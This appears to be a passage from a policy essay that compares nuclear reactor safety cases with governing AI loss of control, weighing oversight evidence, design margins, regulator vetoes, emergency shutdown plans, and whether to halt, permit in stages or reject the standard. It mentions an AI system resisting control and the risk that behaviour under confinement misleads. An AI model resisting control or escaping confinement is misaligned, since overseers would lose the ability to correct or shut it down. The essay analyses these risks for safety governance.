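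The developer would need evidence from the model's whole life, as a reactor vessel manufacturer does for the vessel. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Training records would matter too, since the Flamanville case showed that unreliable manufacturing records can undermine confidence in a component. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits of the controls themselves, because organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong. But some of this evidence goes out of date whenever the developer replaces the model, which may happen within months.

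Margins for error would be even harder to provide. When engineers can't estimate with confidence how often an extreme flood or earthquake will occur, the IAEA advises them to add a margin to the level they design for. A developer could design its safeguards for a model much more capable than its tests indicate. But while an engineer can calculate how much stress a steel dome will bear, nobody has a comparable way to determine how capable a model can be before a safeguard fails to contain it.

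Somebody outside the company would have to review all this and have the power to reject it. Anthropic's outside reviewers, for example, have no veto. An official regulator could have one, but Leveson warns in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety standards can take years to develop or change. That is a serious problem for a technology that moves as fast as AI.

Emergency plans would still be necessary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading on stock markets, and planned escalation against an AI system that resists control. It also recommends protecting supplies of food, medicine and power, so that officials would be more willing to order a drastic shutdown. These measures could limit a bounded loss of control. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan can help, so safety depends entirely on prevention,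 as it does for the failure of a reactor vessel.

### Halt, permit by stages or reject the standard

If a developer can't make this case, people who accept the whole procedure may still disagree about what should happen next.

A nuclear regulator that enforces the rule would refuse to license the design. The equivalent for AI would be to stop building systems that could cause a permanent loss of control until somebody can show that they won't. Barrett and colleagues do not try to settle which models developers should build, but they note that their kind of analysis could reveal that a system is uncontrollable and so should not be built. The main reason for a halt is that nobody gets a second chance after an irreversible mistake. The main difficulty is enforcement, because if only careful developers stopped, others would continue the work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes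 resilience as politically easier to achieve than a pause. That is a good reason to start on resilience now, but it doesn't show that resilience would be enough.

Regulators could instead permit AI in stages, starting with confined systems and then allowing systems whose actions people can easily reverse. Each new power would require a new safety case. This approach would keep many of the benefits of AI and produce evidence along the way. Bye reasons similarly that fully autonomous reactors might be acceptable deep underground in a remote place, or on the moon, because the worst accident there would do less harm.

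But a stage without accidents may just be lucky, and Barrett and colleagues list relaxing the rules after such a period as one route to loss of control. People would also depend more on AI at each stage, which would make it harder to go back. A system's behaviour under confinement may be a poor guide to what it would do with enough power to cause a catastrophe.

Critics could reject the standard because useful general-purpose systems may never meet it. Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society will avoid a loss of control threat forever, which suggests that elimination may be the wrong goal. A rule that nobody can meet either becomes a ban or tempts developers to write safety cases that only look convincing. A ban could also cause deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines, just as closing German reactors led to deaths from coal pollution.

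Defenders of the standard could reply that it would still allow narrow systems, including many that help with medical research. They could add that if nobody can show that a system is safe, the problem may be with the system rather than the standard. Critics would also need another rule for deciding when a permanent catastrophe is unlikely enough. The British test of gross disproportion is one candidate, but applying it would require putting a monetary value on humanity's control of its own future.

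Much of this disagreement depends on whether developers could recognise the last safe stage before they passed it. If they could, permitting development in stages would provide most of AI's benefits at little extra risk. If they couldn't, it might only delay the disaster, and the case for a halt would be much stronger.
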